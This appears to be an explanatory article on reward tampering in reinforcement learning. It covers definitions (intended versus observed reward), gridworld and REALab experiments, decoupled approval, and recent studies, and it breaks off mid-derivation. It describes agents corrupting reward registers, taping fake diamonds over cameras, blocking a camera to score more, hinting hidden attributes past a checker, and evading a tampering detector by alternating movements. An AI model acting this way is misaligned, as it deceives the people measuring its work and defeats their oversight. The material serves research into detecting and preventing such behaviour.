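# Reward tampering and re-encoding: when a reinforcement learning agent has changed its own reward

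## The reward signal and what it would mean to change it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, called the reward, and over time it does more of whatever has brought higher rewards. Engineers have applied the method to backgammon, Go, robot control and energy storage. In a working machine, the reward has to exist as something physical, such as a voltage on a wire, a value in computer memory or a score that a person has typed in.

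A reward signal is physical, so it can be changed, sometimes by the machine that learns from it. Researchers call the change reward tampering when the machine improperly influences the process that produces its reward. But a machine can also change the signal without tampering, by storing the same reward in a different code, just as a thermometer can switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius without the room getting any colder. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a reward is and how it reaches the learner.

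### Agents, states and actions

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and delivers a reward. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action, and learning means improving the policy. For example, a robot might pick metal and plastic parts off a belt and drop each one into one of two bins. The state includes the part in the gripper and the position of the arm. The actions are dropping the part in the left bin or the right bin, and one possible policy is to drop metal on the left and plastic on the right.

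The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that gives the reward for each state. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. If an episode lasts m steps and Rₜ is the reward at step t, the agent's objective is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

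G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

A robot that receives 1 for each correctly sorted part and 0 for each mistake ends with a total reward of G = 7 if it sorts seven out of ten parts correctly. When a task has no natural end, researchers usually give later rewards less and less weight so that the sum stays finite.

Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the conventional theory takes the reward signal as given and leaves out the processes that generate it. For a problem to be well posed, the reward need only be some function from states to numbers. Barto counts this as a strength because it let the theory advance without assumptions about where rewards come from in particular cases. However, an MDP therefore doesn't represent the channel that carries the reward to the agent unless someone explicitly adds it.

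Barto also warns against equating the agent with the whole robot. The agent is the component that handles reward-based learning, and its environment is everything else, including the motors, the camera and whatever produces the reward signal inside the robot's own casing. Barto calls the source of the reward signal the critic, and in an animal it is part of the nervous system. Textbooks place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it at will would have no fixed task to learn. But this convention doesn't physically prevent a robot from using its gripper to change its own wiring. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) also remark, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, that people often count the machinery behind the reward as part of the agent.

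### From event to number

Everitt and colleagues call this machinery the reward process. It typically includes a mechanism that collects sensory data and a program that turns the data into a reward, and it may include a way for the user to update the program. In their formulas, the program's output is the reward the agent receives. Questions about the signal itself require dividing the process further, because something physical lies between the program and the learner.

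Suppose the robot drops a metal part into the metal bin. A camera above the bins, the sensor, turns this event into image data. The implemented reward function, which is the program or device that computes the reward, takes the image and returns a value, in this case 1. That value must then reach the part of the robot that learns. A writer, the mechanism that sets the signal according to what happened, puts a matching physical state into the reward register, which is the object or memory location that holds the current reward. A reader turns that state back into a number, which the learning update uses to adjust the policy.

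A simple learning update keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reward:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If the estimate for dropping metal into the metal bin is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.55 and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.45. The formula uses whatever number the reader outputs and has no term for the part, the camera or the voltage. Some agents also learn to predict future reward, and reinforce an action when the prediction rises. Barto distinguishes these predictions, which arise inside the agent, from the primary signal, which comes from outside it.

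Each link can fail separately. A smear on the lens can make plastic look like metal, a bug in the program can score the wrong bin as correct, a short circuit can put the wrong voltage in the register, and a badly calibrated reader can misread a correct voltage. The learning update runs the same way in all these cases. Where a person scores the robot's work by hand, their eyes and judgement replace the camera and the program, but the score must still pass through some register before the robot can learn from it.

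### Three things called reward

When people talk about a reinforcement learning system, "reward" can mean the value the designer intended, the number the system computed, or the physical state that carries the number.

The intended reward is the value an outcome would get from a function that rewarded exactly the task the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written that function down. The MDP framework assumes that a designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task, and Everitt and colleagues question this assumption. Suppose the robot's program adds 1 each time a part lands in the correct bin. A robot that repeatedly lifts the same part out and drops it back in collects a reward each time without sorting anything new. This is called reward gaming. The reward process works as built, but the function the designer wrote differs from the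 one the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming as tampering, because tampering requires influence on the reward process itself.

When a register sits between the implemented reward function and the reader, each of them outputs a reward value. In a system that works correctly, the two values agree. If they differ, the reader's value is the observed reward, the one the agent receives, because the learning update uses it. Changing the rewards does not always change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that can end, adding a constant can change the ranking. For example, a robot that receives −1 per step until it gets out of a maze does best to leave quickly, but if 2 is added to every reward, it receives +1 per step and does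 best to stay.

The physical state might be 5 volts, a charge in a memory cell or ink on a form. The reward value it carries depends on the writer and the reader. As Barto observes, a signal of zero means "no reward" and adds nothing to the sum. But in a robot that uses 0 volts for a reward of zero, the writer still has to produce the 0 volts, and a cut cable would produce the same state.

Psychologists and neuroscientists draw a related distinction between rewards, which are objects or events such as food, and reward signals, which neurons produce in the brain. Olds and Milner (1954) separated the two in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, which found that rats would work for electrical stimulation of their own brains. *Wireheading*, an older word for tampering, loosely means taking control of the reward or its measurement instead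 of doing the task. The idea has its roots in these experiments, but the word is usually traced to Larry Niven's science fiction, in which "wireheads" run current into the pleasure centres of their brains.

Thompson's biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's own account of the experiments. Olds withheld food from a rat for 24 hours, then put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. Halfway down the right arm, it received the electric stimulus. It learned to go there, stopped at that spot every time and never went on to the food. Later retellings have made the effect sound stronger than it was. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but Olds describes an early animal that fell asleep after several rounds of stimulation. Another pressed its lever about seven times after he cut the current, then went to sleep.

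Critics at the time objected that the current might be activating a feeding centre, in which case the reward signal would not have been so clearly separated from food. Thompson reports that Olds and two co-workers tested this in 1971 with microelectrodes that stimulated very small regions of tissue. They found sites that produced only drinking, sites that produced only eating, and a fairly wide region that produced only self-stimulation, although some sites gave mixed effects. Thompson concludes that the brain does appear to have a partially separable reward system.

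### The sorting robot's reward wire

A robot allows cleaner cases than a rat, because its builder knows what every link does. Let the sorting robot's reward register be a single wire. When a part lands in the correct bin, the writer puts 5 volts on the wire. When a part lands in the wrong bin, the writer puts 0 volts on it. The reader turns 5 volts into a reward of 1 and 0 volts into a reward of 0. Now take five copies of this robot and make one change to each:

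- (a) The writer and the reader both swap the voltages. Success now puts 0 volts on the wire and failure puts 5 volts on it, while the reader turns 0 volts into 1 and 5 volts into 0.
- (b) Only the reader swaps. The writer still puts 5 volts on the wire for success, but the reader turns 5 volts into 0 and 0 volts into 1.
- (c) The reader returns 1 whatever the voltage.
- (d) Something holds the wire at 5 volts, whatever the writer does.
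- (e) The robot's notes begin to call 5 volts "bad". Nothing else changes, and no part of the reward process uses the notes.

Following each outcome along the wire gives these values:

| | Wire after success | Wire after failure | Reward after success | Reward after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 5 V | 0 V | 1 | 0 |
| (a) | 0 V | 5 V | 1 | 0 |
| (b) | 5 V | 0 V | 0 | 1 |
| (c) | 5 V | 0 V | 1 | 1 |
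| (d) | 5 V | 5 V | 1 | 1 |
| (e) | 5 V | 0 V | 1 | 0 |

A technician could make any of these changes, and a fault could cause some of them. A change can count as tampering by the agent only if the agent's own actions cause it. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event when doing so is a means to more reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, this requires that the agent can cause the event and that the event increases the agent's observed reward. If a robot keeps sorting seven parts out of ten correctly, changes (a) and (e) leave its total reward at 7, (b) cuts it to 3, and (c) and (d) raise it to 10.

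The first question the list raises is whether an agent that reinterprets its signal is manipulating its reward. In (b) and (c) the wire carries the same voltages as before, but the change in how they are read alters the reward process, because the reader is part of that process and the learning update uses its output. In (e) the robot has also reinterpreted 5 volts, in some sense, but no number in the process has changed.

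Relabelling changes only the names or meanings that someone gives to physical states. Re-encoding physically changes which register states carry which reward values, so it can't be dismissed as a change of names, and it may or may not leave the old reward process in place. Whether it does is a problem of individuation, since the answer depends on what makes something the same reward process across a change. If the voltages determine this, (a) has replaced the reward process and (c) has left it alone. If the numbers determine it, (c) has replaced the process and (a) has left it alone.

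## Tampering defined by conditions on the reward process

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking the conditions under which the designer built the reward function to work. They don't try to say what makes a reward process the same from one moment to the next. Whether success puts 5 volts or 0 volts on the sorting robot's wire therefore matters only if the designer has made the voltage one of the conditions.

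The first version of their paper, from August 2019, used a simpler description. An agent normally changes the world to fit its objective, as when an image classifier finds the right label for a picture. A tampering agent changes the objective to fit the world, for example by making every label count as correct. The 2019 version distinguished tampering from accidents and user corrections by what initiated the change. But an agent can help initiate its own correction. A robot that drives to its user for a software update has caused a change in its reward function, and few people would call that tampering. The 2021 revision can handle this case because it states separately which conditions the designer has in mind.

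### The intended and the implemented function

Everitt and colleagues write a reward as R(S; Θ). S is the state of the world, and Θ, the Greek letter theta, stands for parameters that settle how much each feature of the state is worth. The task the designer wants done has one set of parameters, Θ\*. The program that is actually running at time t has another, Θₜ. The same state can therefore have two rewards:

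observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ\*)

The intended parameters Θ\* have no time index because the intended task stays fixed. The current parameters Θₜ can change at every step, and the probability of each new value depends on Θₜ, Θ\*, the state and the agent's action. This probability covers both updates by the user and interference by the agent, so it can't be used on its own to tell which changes are improper.

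Everitt and colleagues define tampering using what they call the intended-RF conditions, where RF is short for reward function. Roughly, these are the circumstances in which the designer can count on the implemented function to match the intended one, or on the user to correct it. Formally, they are a subset of all state-action pairs, each of which combines a situation with something the agent might do in it. The reward process works as the designer planned while the agent stays within this subset, and the agent tampers with its reward function if it leaves.

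A causal influence diagram shows how such an agent could profit. It is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects, with separate symbols for the agent's decisions and for its rewards. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trace two kinds of path from the agent's first action, A₁, to a later reward such as R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

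The agent can earn reward along the path through S₂ by changing things in the world, which is what the designer wants, or along the path through Θ₂ by altering the implemented reward function. If the second path exists, tampering may be an instrumental goal for an agent that maximises observed reward, unless the implemented function already gives the highest possible reward in every state, so that the agent has nothing to gain.

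The arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ means only that the agent's action can affect the parameters. The diagram would include this arrow even if the agent could affect them only by visiting the user and accepting a correction. The diagram can therefore show where tampering could happen, but distinguishing tampering from cooperation requires further conditions.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent moves from square to square and can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The observed reward at each step is

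Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent stands on a parameter's tile, the parameter flips. When the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The implemented reward function starts with these values swapped, so it rewards rocks. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

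Suppose the diamond and both rocks end up in the goal area. The intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent has set both parameters to +1, the observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3. The same arithmetic gives the rewards for three ways of playing, counted for a single step after the agent has finished pushing:

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
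|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, gathers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, gathers the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1, gathers everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

Breaking either condition yields more reward than keeping both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will set both parameters to +1 and collect everything.

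Under this definition, changing the reward function is neither necessary nor sufficient for tampering. The agent that avoids the user has tampered by dodging a correction, even though its reward function never changes. The agent that visits the user changes its reward function by its own action but has not tampered.

In their article on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues trained agents in a variant of this world based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by tampering. Compared with an agent that judged its plans by its current reward function, it received more observed reward but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The experimenters had made tampering easy, so the result doesn't indicate how often agents find ways to tamper elsewhere.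 But it does show that a high observed reward isn't evidence that the reward process is intact.

Under this definition, the sorting robot whose writer and reader both swap their voltages can tamper without gaining anything. If the designer's conditions ban touching the reward wiring and the robot makes the swap itself, it has tampered. Yet every outcome still earns the same reward, so Θ has the same value as before. A designer who cared only about the rewards could leave harmless rewiring off the list of forbidden actions, and then the same swap would not count as tampering.

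### Fake diamonds on the lens

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. To model this, Everitt and colleagues let the reward function see an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state itself:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Here Θᴼₜ describes how the observation relates to the features of the state that matter for the task. Some variation in this relation is normal. For example, a robot changes its camera's view when it turns its head. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes the relation outside the range the designer intended. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

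In the gridworld version, the agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it saw when it last viewed the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent wherever it goes, so Everitt and colleagues compare them to pictures that the agent tapes to part of its camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent does best by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If the four squares it sees there are all goal squares and each diamond is worth 1, its observed reward is 4, although the whole grid contains one real diamond.

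When the agent holds a picture of a diamond up to its camera, the camera in one sense works exactly as before, because it still records whatever is in front of it. If the state includes everything in the world, pictures and tape as well as diamonds, then the function from states to images hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they define input tampering by the features relevant to the task instead of by the full state.

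They explain the relation, somewhat loosely by their own account, in terms of intervention, which means changing a task-relevant feature and observing the effect on the input to the reward function. Normally, if someone carries the diamond out of the goal area, it disappears from the image. If a picture is held over the lens, the image still shows a diamond. The picture breaks the link between diamonds and the image but leaves the link between the full state and the image intact.

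The result of this test depends on which feature the tester changes, so deciding whether a picture in front of a camera is tampering requires knowing what the camera was there to detect. For example, a robot in an archive might have the job of holding old photographs up to a camera so that a program can catalogue them. When it holds up a photograph of a diamond, the program registers a diamond and the robot gets its reward. The robot has put the same kind of object in the same place as the cheating agent did, with the same effect on the image. But here the task-relevant feature is which photograph the robot is holding, and the image shows that correctly.

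Input tampering is also harder to check for than a change in the reward function. Anyone with access to the implemented function can run it on any string of bits and see the reward. But the relation between diamonds and images takes a state of the world as input, so testing it requires moving diamonds around or using a very good simulation of doing so.

### Tampering and gaming

Researchers use *reward hacking* as a general term for getting reward without doing the task as intended. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it into gaming and tampering. The paper lists parts of the reward process that a tampering agent might interfere with: the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observation the function uses, the function's code, and the machine register that holds the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues adopt this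 distinction and sort tampering into types by whether the agent interferes with the reward function, its training feedback, or its inputs.

Two video games show the difference between gaming a reward and tampering with it. In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points from the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The scoring worked as written, and the agent gamed it. *Super Mario World* has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through moves made inside the game. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent could in theory use it to program itself a higher score, which would be tampering. The agent acts only through the game's controls in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the action gets its reward through the scoring rules or by changing them.

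Leike and colleagues expect a more accurate reward function to help against gaming, but tampering may require software and hardware that are harder to interfere with. For example, a better rule for scoring boat races would not fix a bug that lets the player overwrite the score.

The amount of reward the agent gains, or the harm it does to the task, can't draw the line. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of hacking that compares a true reward function with a proxy, the imperfect substitute that the agent optimises. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its total under the true function. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

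J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the intended reward. In the gridworld, we can treat the observed reward as the proxy. Switching from the policy that visits the user to the one that sets both parameters to +1 raises the observed reward in the final position from 1 to 3 and lowers the intended reward from 1 to −1. The circling boat also scores more points while racing worse. The inequalities hold in both cases, but only the gridworld agent has tampered with its reward.

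An older measure has the same limit. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, defined misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the human's, after putting both on a common scale. This measures how much the two utilities differ, but contains no information about how the agent got its reward.

Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a type of reward tampering, but they also describe it as a specific variety of gaming, in which the agent feeds false input to the implemented reward function. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different systems. The agent games the reward function by exploiting a weakness in it, since the function rewards images of diamonds whether or not the diamonds are real. It also tampers with the whole reward process, from camera to learner, by interfering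 with one of its parts. Whether a fake diamond on the lens counts as gaming or tampering therefore depends on whether the camera is part of what the agent is supposed to leave alone. It is tampering if the reward process is defined as starting with events in the world and including the sensor.

Later authors haven't settled on common terms. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction but calls the manipulation of measurement *wireheading* and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) separates reward tampering, which it defines as direct interference with reward mechanisms, from wireheading, which it defines as an agent's modification of its own reward processing. A sorting robot that rewired its own reader would fit both definitions.

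### Why a standard MDP is not enough

Skalse and colleagues think the distinction between tampering and gaming is "somewhat imprecise". They argue that if the effects of tampering show up in the state, a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering. In the gridworld, a designer could add a rule that subtracts 10 whenever the agent has visited a parameter tile. The tampering policy would then earn 3 − 10 = −7, and the agent would do better to leave the tiles alone. If the designer forgot the rule, visiting the tiles would look like gaming, because the agent would be exploiting a mistake in the reward function.

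Everitt and colleagues explain why such a penalty is harder to implement in a machine than to write on paper. The code that subtracts 10 is part of the implemented reward function, so an agent that can rewrite the function can also delete the penalty. Skalse and colleagues are right about a penalty that the agent cannot change, but tampering is a worry because the agent may be able to change the reward function. Their objection still holds against attempts to find the distinction in the mathematics of an ordinary MDP.

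Everitt and colleagues concede that reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", because their definition depends on the intended-RF conditions and on someone interpreting part of the environment as an implemented reward function. If we add the two parameters to the state, alongside the positions of the rocks and the diamond, one fixed function computes the reward from the state, and the result is an ordinary MDP. In that MDP, the parameter tiles are two more squares that change the state when the agent steps on them.

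The same grid could also describe a trading game. The player brings diamonds and rocks to a market, where two price boards determine whether each sells at a profit or a loss. Stepping on a board flips its price, and visiting an inspector resets both boards. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards are the same as in the gridworld. A player who makes both goods profitable and then sells everything has played the trading game well, but an agent that makes the same moves in the gridworld has tampered with its reward. Because the two games are the same MDP, a test based only on the MDP cannot count these moves as tampering in the gridworld and as good play in the trading game.

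*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a different division of reward hacking. It separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the agent exploits bugs or gaps in an environment with too few constraints. It calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints specify the task together. A designer can often remove the same bad behaviour by changing either one.

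The definition of tampering as breaking the intended-RF conditions needs so much interpretation before anyone can apply it that it may be circular. Everitt and colleagues note that these conditions typically include that the agent does not tamper. Someone who didn't already know what tampering was couldn't learn it from a definition that includes this condition.

The formal model avoids this circularity because its conditions for tampering mention only states and actions. In the gridworld, they concern the squares around the user and the parameter tiles. A programmer who had never heard of tampering could check a record of the agent's moves against these conditions and always get the right answer. Whether an agent has tampered depends on the model, just as whether a walker has trespassed depends on where the property lines are drawn. Once the model is fixed, the answer is a matter of fact.

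The modeller can only treat something as the implemented reward function if it affects the reward. One can test this by flipping a parameter while leaving the rocks and diamonds where they are, and checking whether the reward changes. The sorting robot's notes about its voltages would fail this causal test, but the price boards in the trading game would pass. The test can rule out things that don't affect the reward, but it doesn't show whether the designer meant the agent to influence the reward through the things that pass.

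The gridworld is small enough for a designer to list every forbidden move in advance. A robot in a workshop can affect its wiring in ways its builder never thought of, and a general rule would have to cover those too. Banning all influence over Θ would also forbid the robot from going to its user for a correction, while banning only improper influence would reintroduce the term "improper", which the list was supposed to replace. If the robot alters its reward in a way that isn't on the list, the change isn't tampering under the formal definition until someone adds the new case, and that person has to judge the change improper on other grounds.

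## Measuring tampering when reward is stored in a physical object

A designer who can't list every forbidden move in advance could instead compare the reward sent to the agent with the reward it receives. If the reward program outputs 4 and the agent receives −1, something changed the reward on the way, whichever move caused it. *REALab* (2020), by Ramana Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated world they built to measure this.

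### No private channel for reward

In most simulated environments, the reward reaches the learning algorithm as a number that nothing inside the simulation can alter. REALab removes that protection in a 3D world with simulated physics, where the agent has a first-person view and can push, carry and throw objects. The reward register is two of these objects, a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them encodes the reward. At each step, a feedback function written by the designer computes the reward and positions the offset block to match. The agent then learns from whatever value the blocks encode.

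Kumar and colleagues model this situation as a corrupt feedback MDP. It starts from an ordinary MDP whose reward function expresses the intended task. At each step, the agent also sends a query K to its user, who answers with feedback D. The query can simply be the action the agent is taking, and the feedback can be the reward for it, but the model also allows other kinds of feedback, such as an expert's demonstrations. The agent sees the answer only after the world has had a chance to alter it:

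true feedback: Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)

observed feedback: D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁)

Here δ is the feedback function and c is the corruption function, which represents everything that can happen to the value between being written and being read. Because c depends on Sₜ₊₁, the state after the agent has acted, an action can change the score the agent receives for it.

Corruption is measured as the gap between D, the value written, and D̃, the value read. An experimenter can calculate it from these two numbers alone, without deciding which of the agent's movements were improper, but has to know D, the true feedback. This is easy in a simulation, where the program that computes D can keep a copy the agent can't touch, but there may be no such copy for a robot in a workshop.

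### Pushing both blocks

The feedback function writes a value to the register by placing the offset block at that distance from the base block's original position. The agent's learning system reads the register by measuring the distance from the base block's current position to the offset block. The value read matches the value written as long as the base block stays in its original position.

In a hypothetical example of these rules, the base block starts at 0 and the offset block at 3. The agent pushes both blocks 5 units in the same direction, and then the feedback function writes a 4.

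| | Base block | Offset block | Last value written | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After the push | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| After the next write | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

After the push, the write rule still measures from 0 but the read rule measures from 5, so any value v written later reads as v − 5. Checking the register immediately afterwards would not reveal this fault, because it would still read 3. A change can therefore break the process without altering the current reading, and a tester would have to write another value and read it back to detect the fault.

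If the agent had pushed only the offset block, the next write would have put that block back in the right place. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) points out that interfering with the base block corrupts every reading that follows, whereas interfering with the offset block corrupts only one.

### Apples, a door and two blocks

Both 2020 papers use a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie around a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to another room with a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

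Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the difference between true and observed feedback exceeded 10.0 at any point. They judged every agent by its return, the total true reward it collected, whatever feedback it had learned from. Their main results were:

| Agent | Feedback it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
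|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded | True reward, sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with detector | Same, minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Score for the action taken, read from the blocks | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Same | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Score for a separately chosen action, read from the blocks | 12% | 11.9 |
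| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Same | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent learned to move a block to where it gave high readings, and it left nearly all the apples alone. An agent that raises every reading by moving the base block also has a reason to avoid the large apple, because that apple ends the episode. Similarly, the robot in the maze did best by staying once 2 was added to every reward.

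Penalising tampering did not fix this. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering. When they tested it on a standard agent not used in its training, it detected every episode in which that agent tampered. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above one half. The new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. A penalty can therefore fail even when the agent has no access to the code that imposes it, because the agent can find movements that the detector does not recognise.

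The approval agents instead learned from a supervisor that scored each action for its long-term usefulness, so an agent could pick the action with the highest expected score and ignore later scores. The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network, not a person, and had learned the task from true rewards. An agent trained this way has no reason to seek out the blocks to raise later scores, but it did tamper when its route to the apples took it past them. In one recorded episode, an approval agent gathered apples until it met a register block, threw the block to get a high score, and went back to the apples.

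Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor scores. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a score on the other. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a two-action world. The supervisor gives the desired action 1 and the tampering action 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for the desired action and 0 + 10 = 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to the score for either action. The agent then receives an average of 6 for the desired action and 5 for tampering, so it learns to prefer the desired action.

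This cancellation depends on an assumption about the corruption:

c(s, k, d) = d + cₛ

Uesato and colleagues assume that the amount added, cₛ, may depend on the state but not on the query k. They prove that the expected update in their policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, is then the same as with uncorrupted feedback. Their version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, needs an extra correction because the policy changes during training. In periods when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering, so high scores become associated with that query. In the two-action world, Q-learning favoured the desired action for over 80% of the steps in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% of runs without it.

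Some such assumption is needed, since no algorithm can learn the task if corruption can take any form. But Uesato and colleagues think theirs is too strong for many real settings, and they say it doesn't hold in REALab either. The assumption fails if an action can raise the score for queries specifically about itself, as when an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. The good results in Unlock Door therefore go beyond what the proof covers. They also depend on a supervisor whose scores were accurate, and each figure in the table comes from only a few training runs.

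The choice of supervisor made a large difference in Seek-Avoid, a second task in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The supervisor in this task had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, while the standard agent tampered in 68%.

### Tampering that leaves no gap

Later experiments have studied tampering with other parts of the reward process. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, which has two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, for a reward of 2 minus a small penalty for each step. An agent that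 optimised only its next reward, and relied on a supervisor's approval to account for later consequences, did not block the camera.

A register check would find nothing wrong here, because the agent receives exactly the reward that the program computes. The interference happens earlier, between the boxes and the camera. Comparing the reward written with the reward read can reveal tampering only if it happens after the program has produced its output. An experimenter could broaden the measure by defining the true feedback as what would have resulted from an undisturbed camera, but would then have to decide what counts as a disturbance, as with the fake diamonds on the lens.

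Farquhar and colleagues also found a limit to approval as a remedy. They tested a method related to decoupled approval that scored each action by having a fixed copy of the agent finish the task and measuring how well it did. In a simulated loan office, the agent had to summarise applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which would have helped predict the right decision. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy picked up the hints. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the supervisor beforehand, not on how it turns out.

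Other recent tests use language models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to the program that scores its answers, and acknowledges that this set-up is artificial. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own supporting code over many rounds. A change to the scoring code in one round carries over into the next, much as a push on the base block spoils every later reading, so an audit that checks each round separately can miss the source of the damage.

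### Accident, neglect and active tampering

Kumar and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate active tampering from a failure to maintain the feedback mechanism. An agent can leave the same gap by throwing a block across the room, bumping into it on the way to an apple, or seeing it slip out of place and doing nothing.

The non-embedded agent in Unlock Door gives a rough idea of how often agents move the blocks by accident. It received its rewards directly, so moving the blocks couldn't earn it anything, yet the measure recorded tampering in 6% of its episodes. The standard agent's 78% is far too high to be accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients also had a rate of 6%, which is what one would expect from an agent that ignores the blocks and sometimes knocks into them. These rates cover thousands of episodes and don't settle whether the agent was tampering in any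 particular one.

Counting the agent's tampering actions instead of measuring the gap has a similar problem. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three simulated needs that grow over time and rewarded them for reducing those needs. Meanwhile, the agents had to learn to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In some runs, an otherwise useless button reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without a working reset button, but in only 2 of 80 runs with one.

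The agents may not have learned to press the button instead of doing the task, because in some cases they pressed it less often than chance. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press it on 14.3% of steps. In one of Metoyer's four set-ups, where needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it on only 6.1%. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a follow-up with a reward produced by an automated search, reports a similar pattern. Success fell from 20 of 20 runs to 4 of 20 with the reset button, although the agents pressed it on only 7.9% of steps.

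Metoyer's agents also did not press the button because doing so was the best way to earn reward. The need-based reward at each step is the fall in a quantity D, the sum of the squares of the three needs. Over a whole episode, the falls and rises cancel except for the first and last values:

total need reward = D at the start − D at the end

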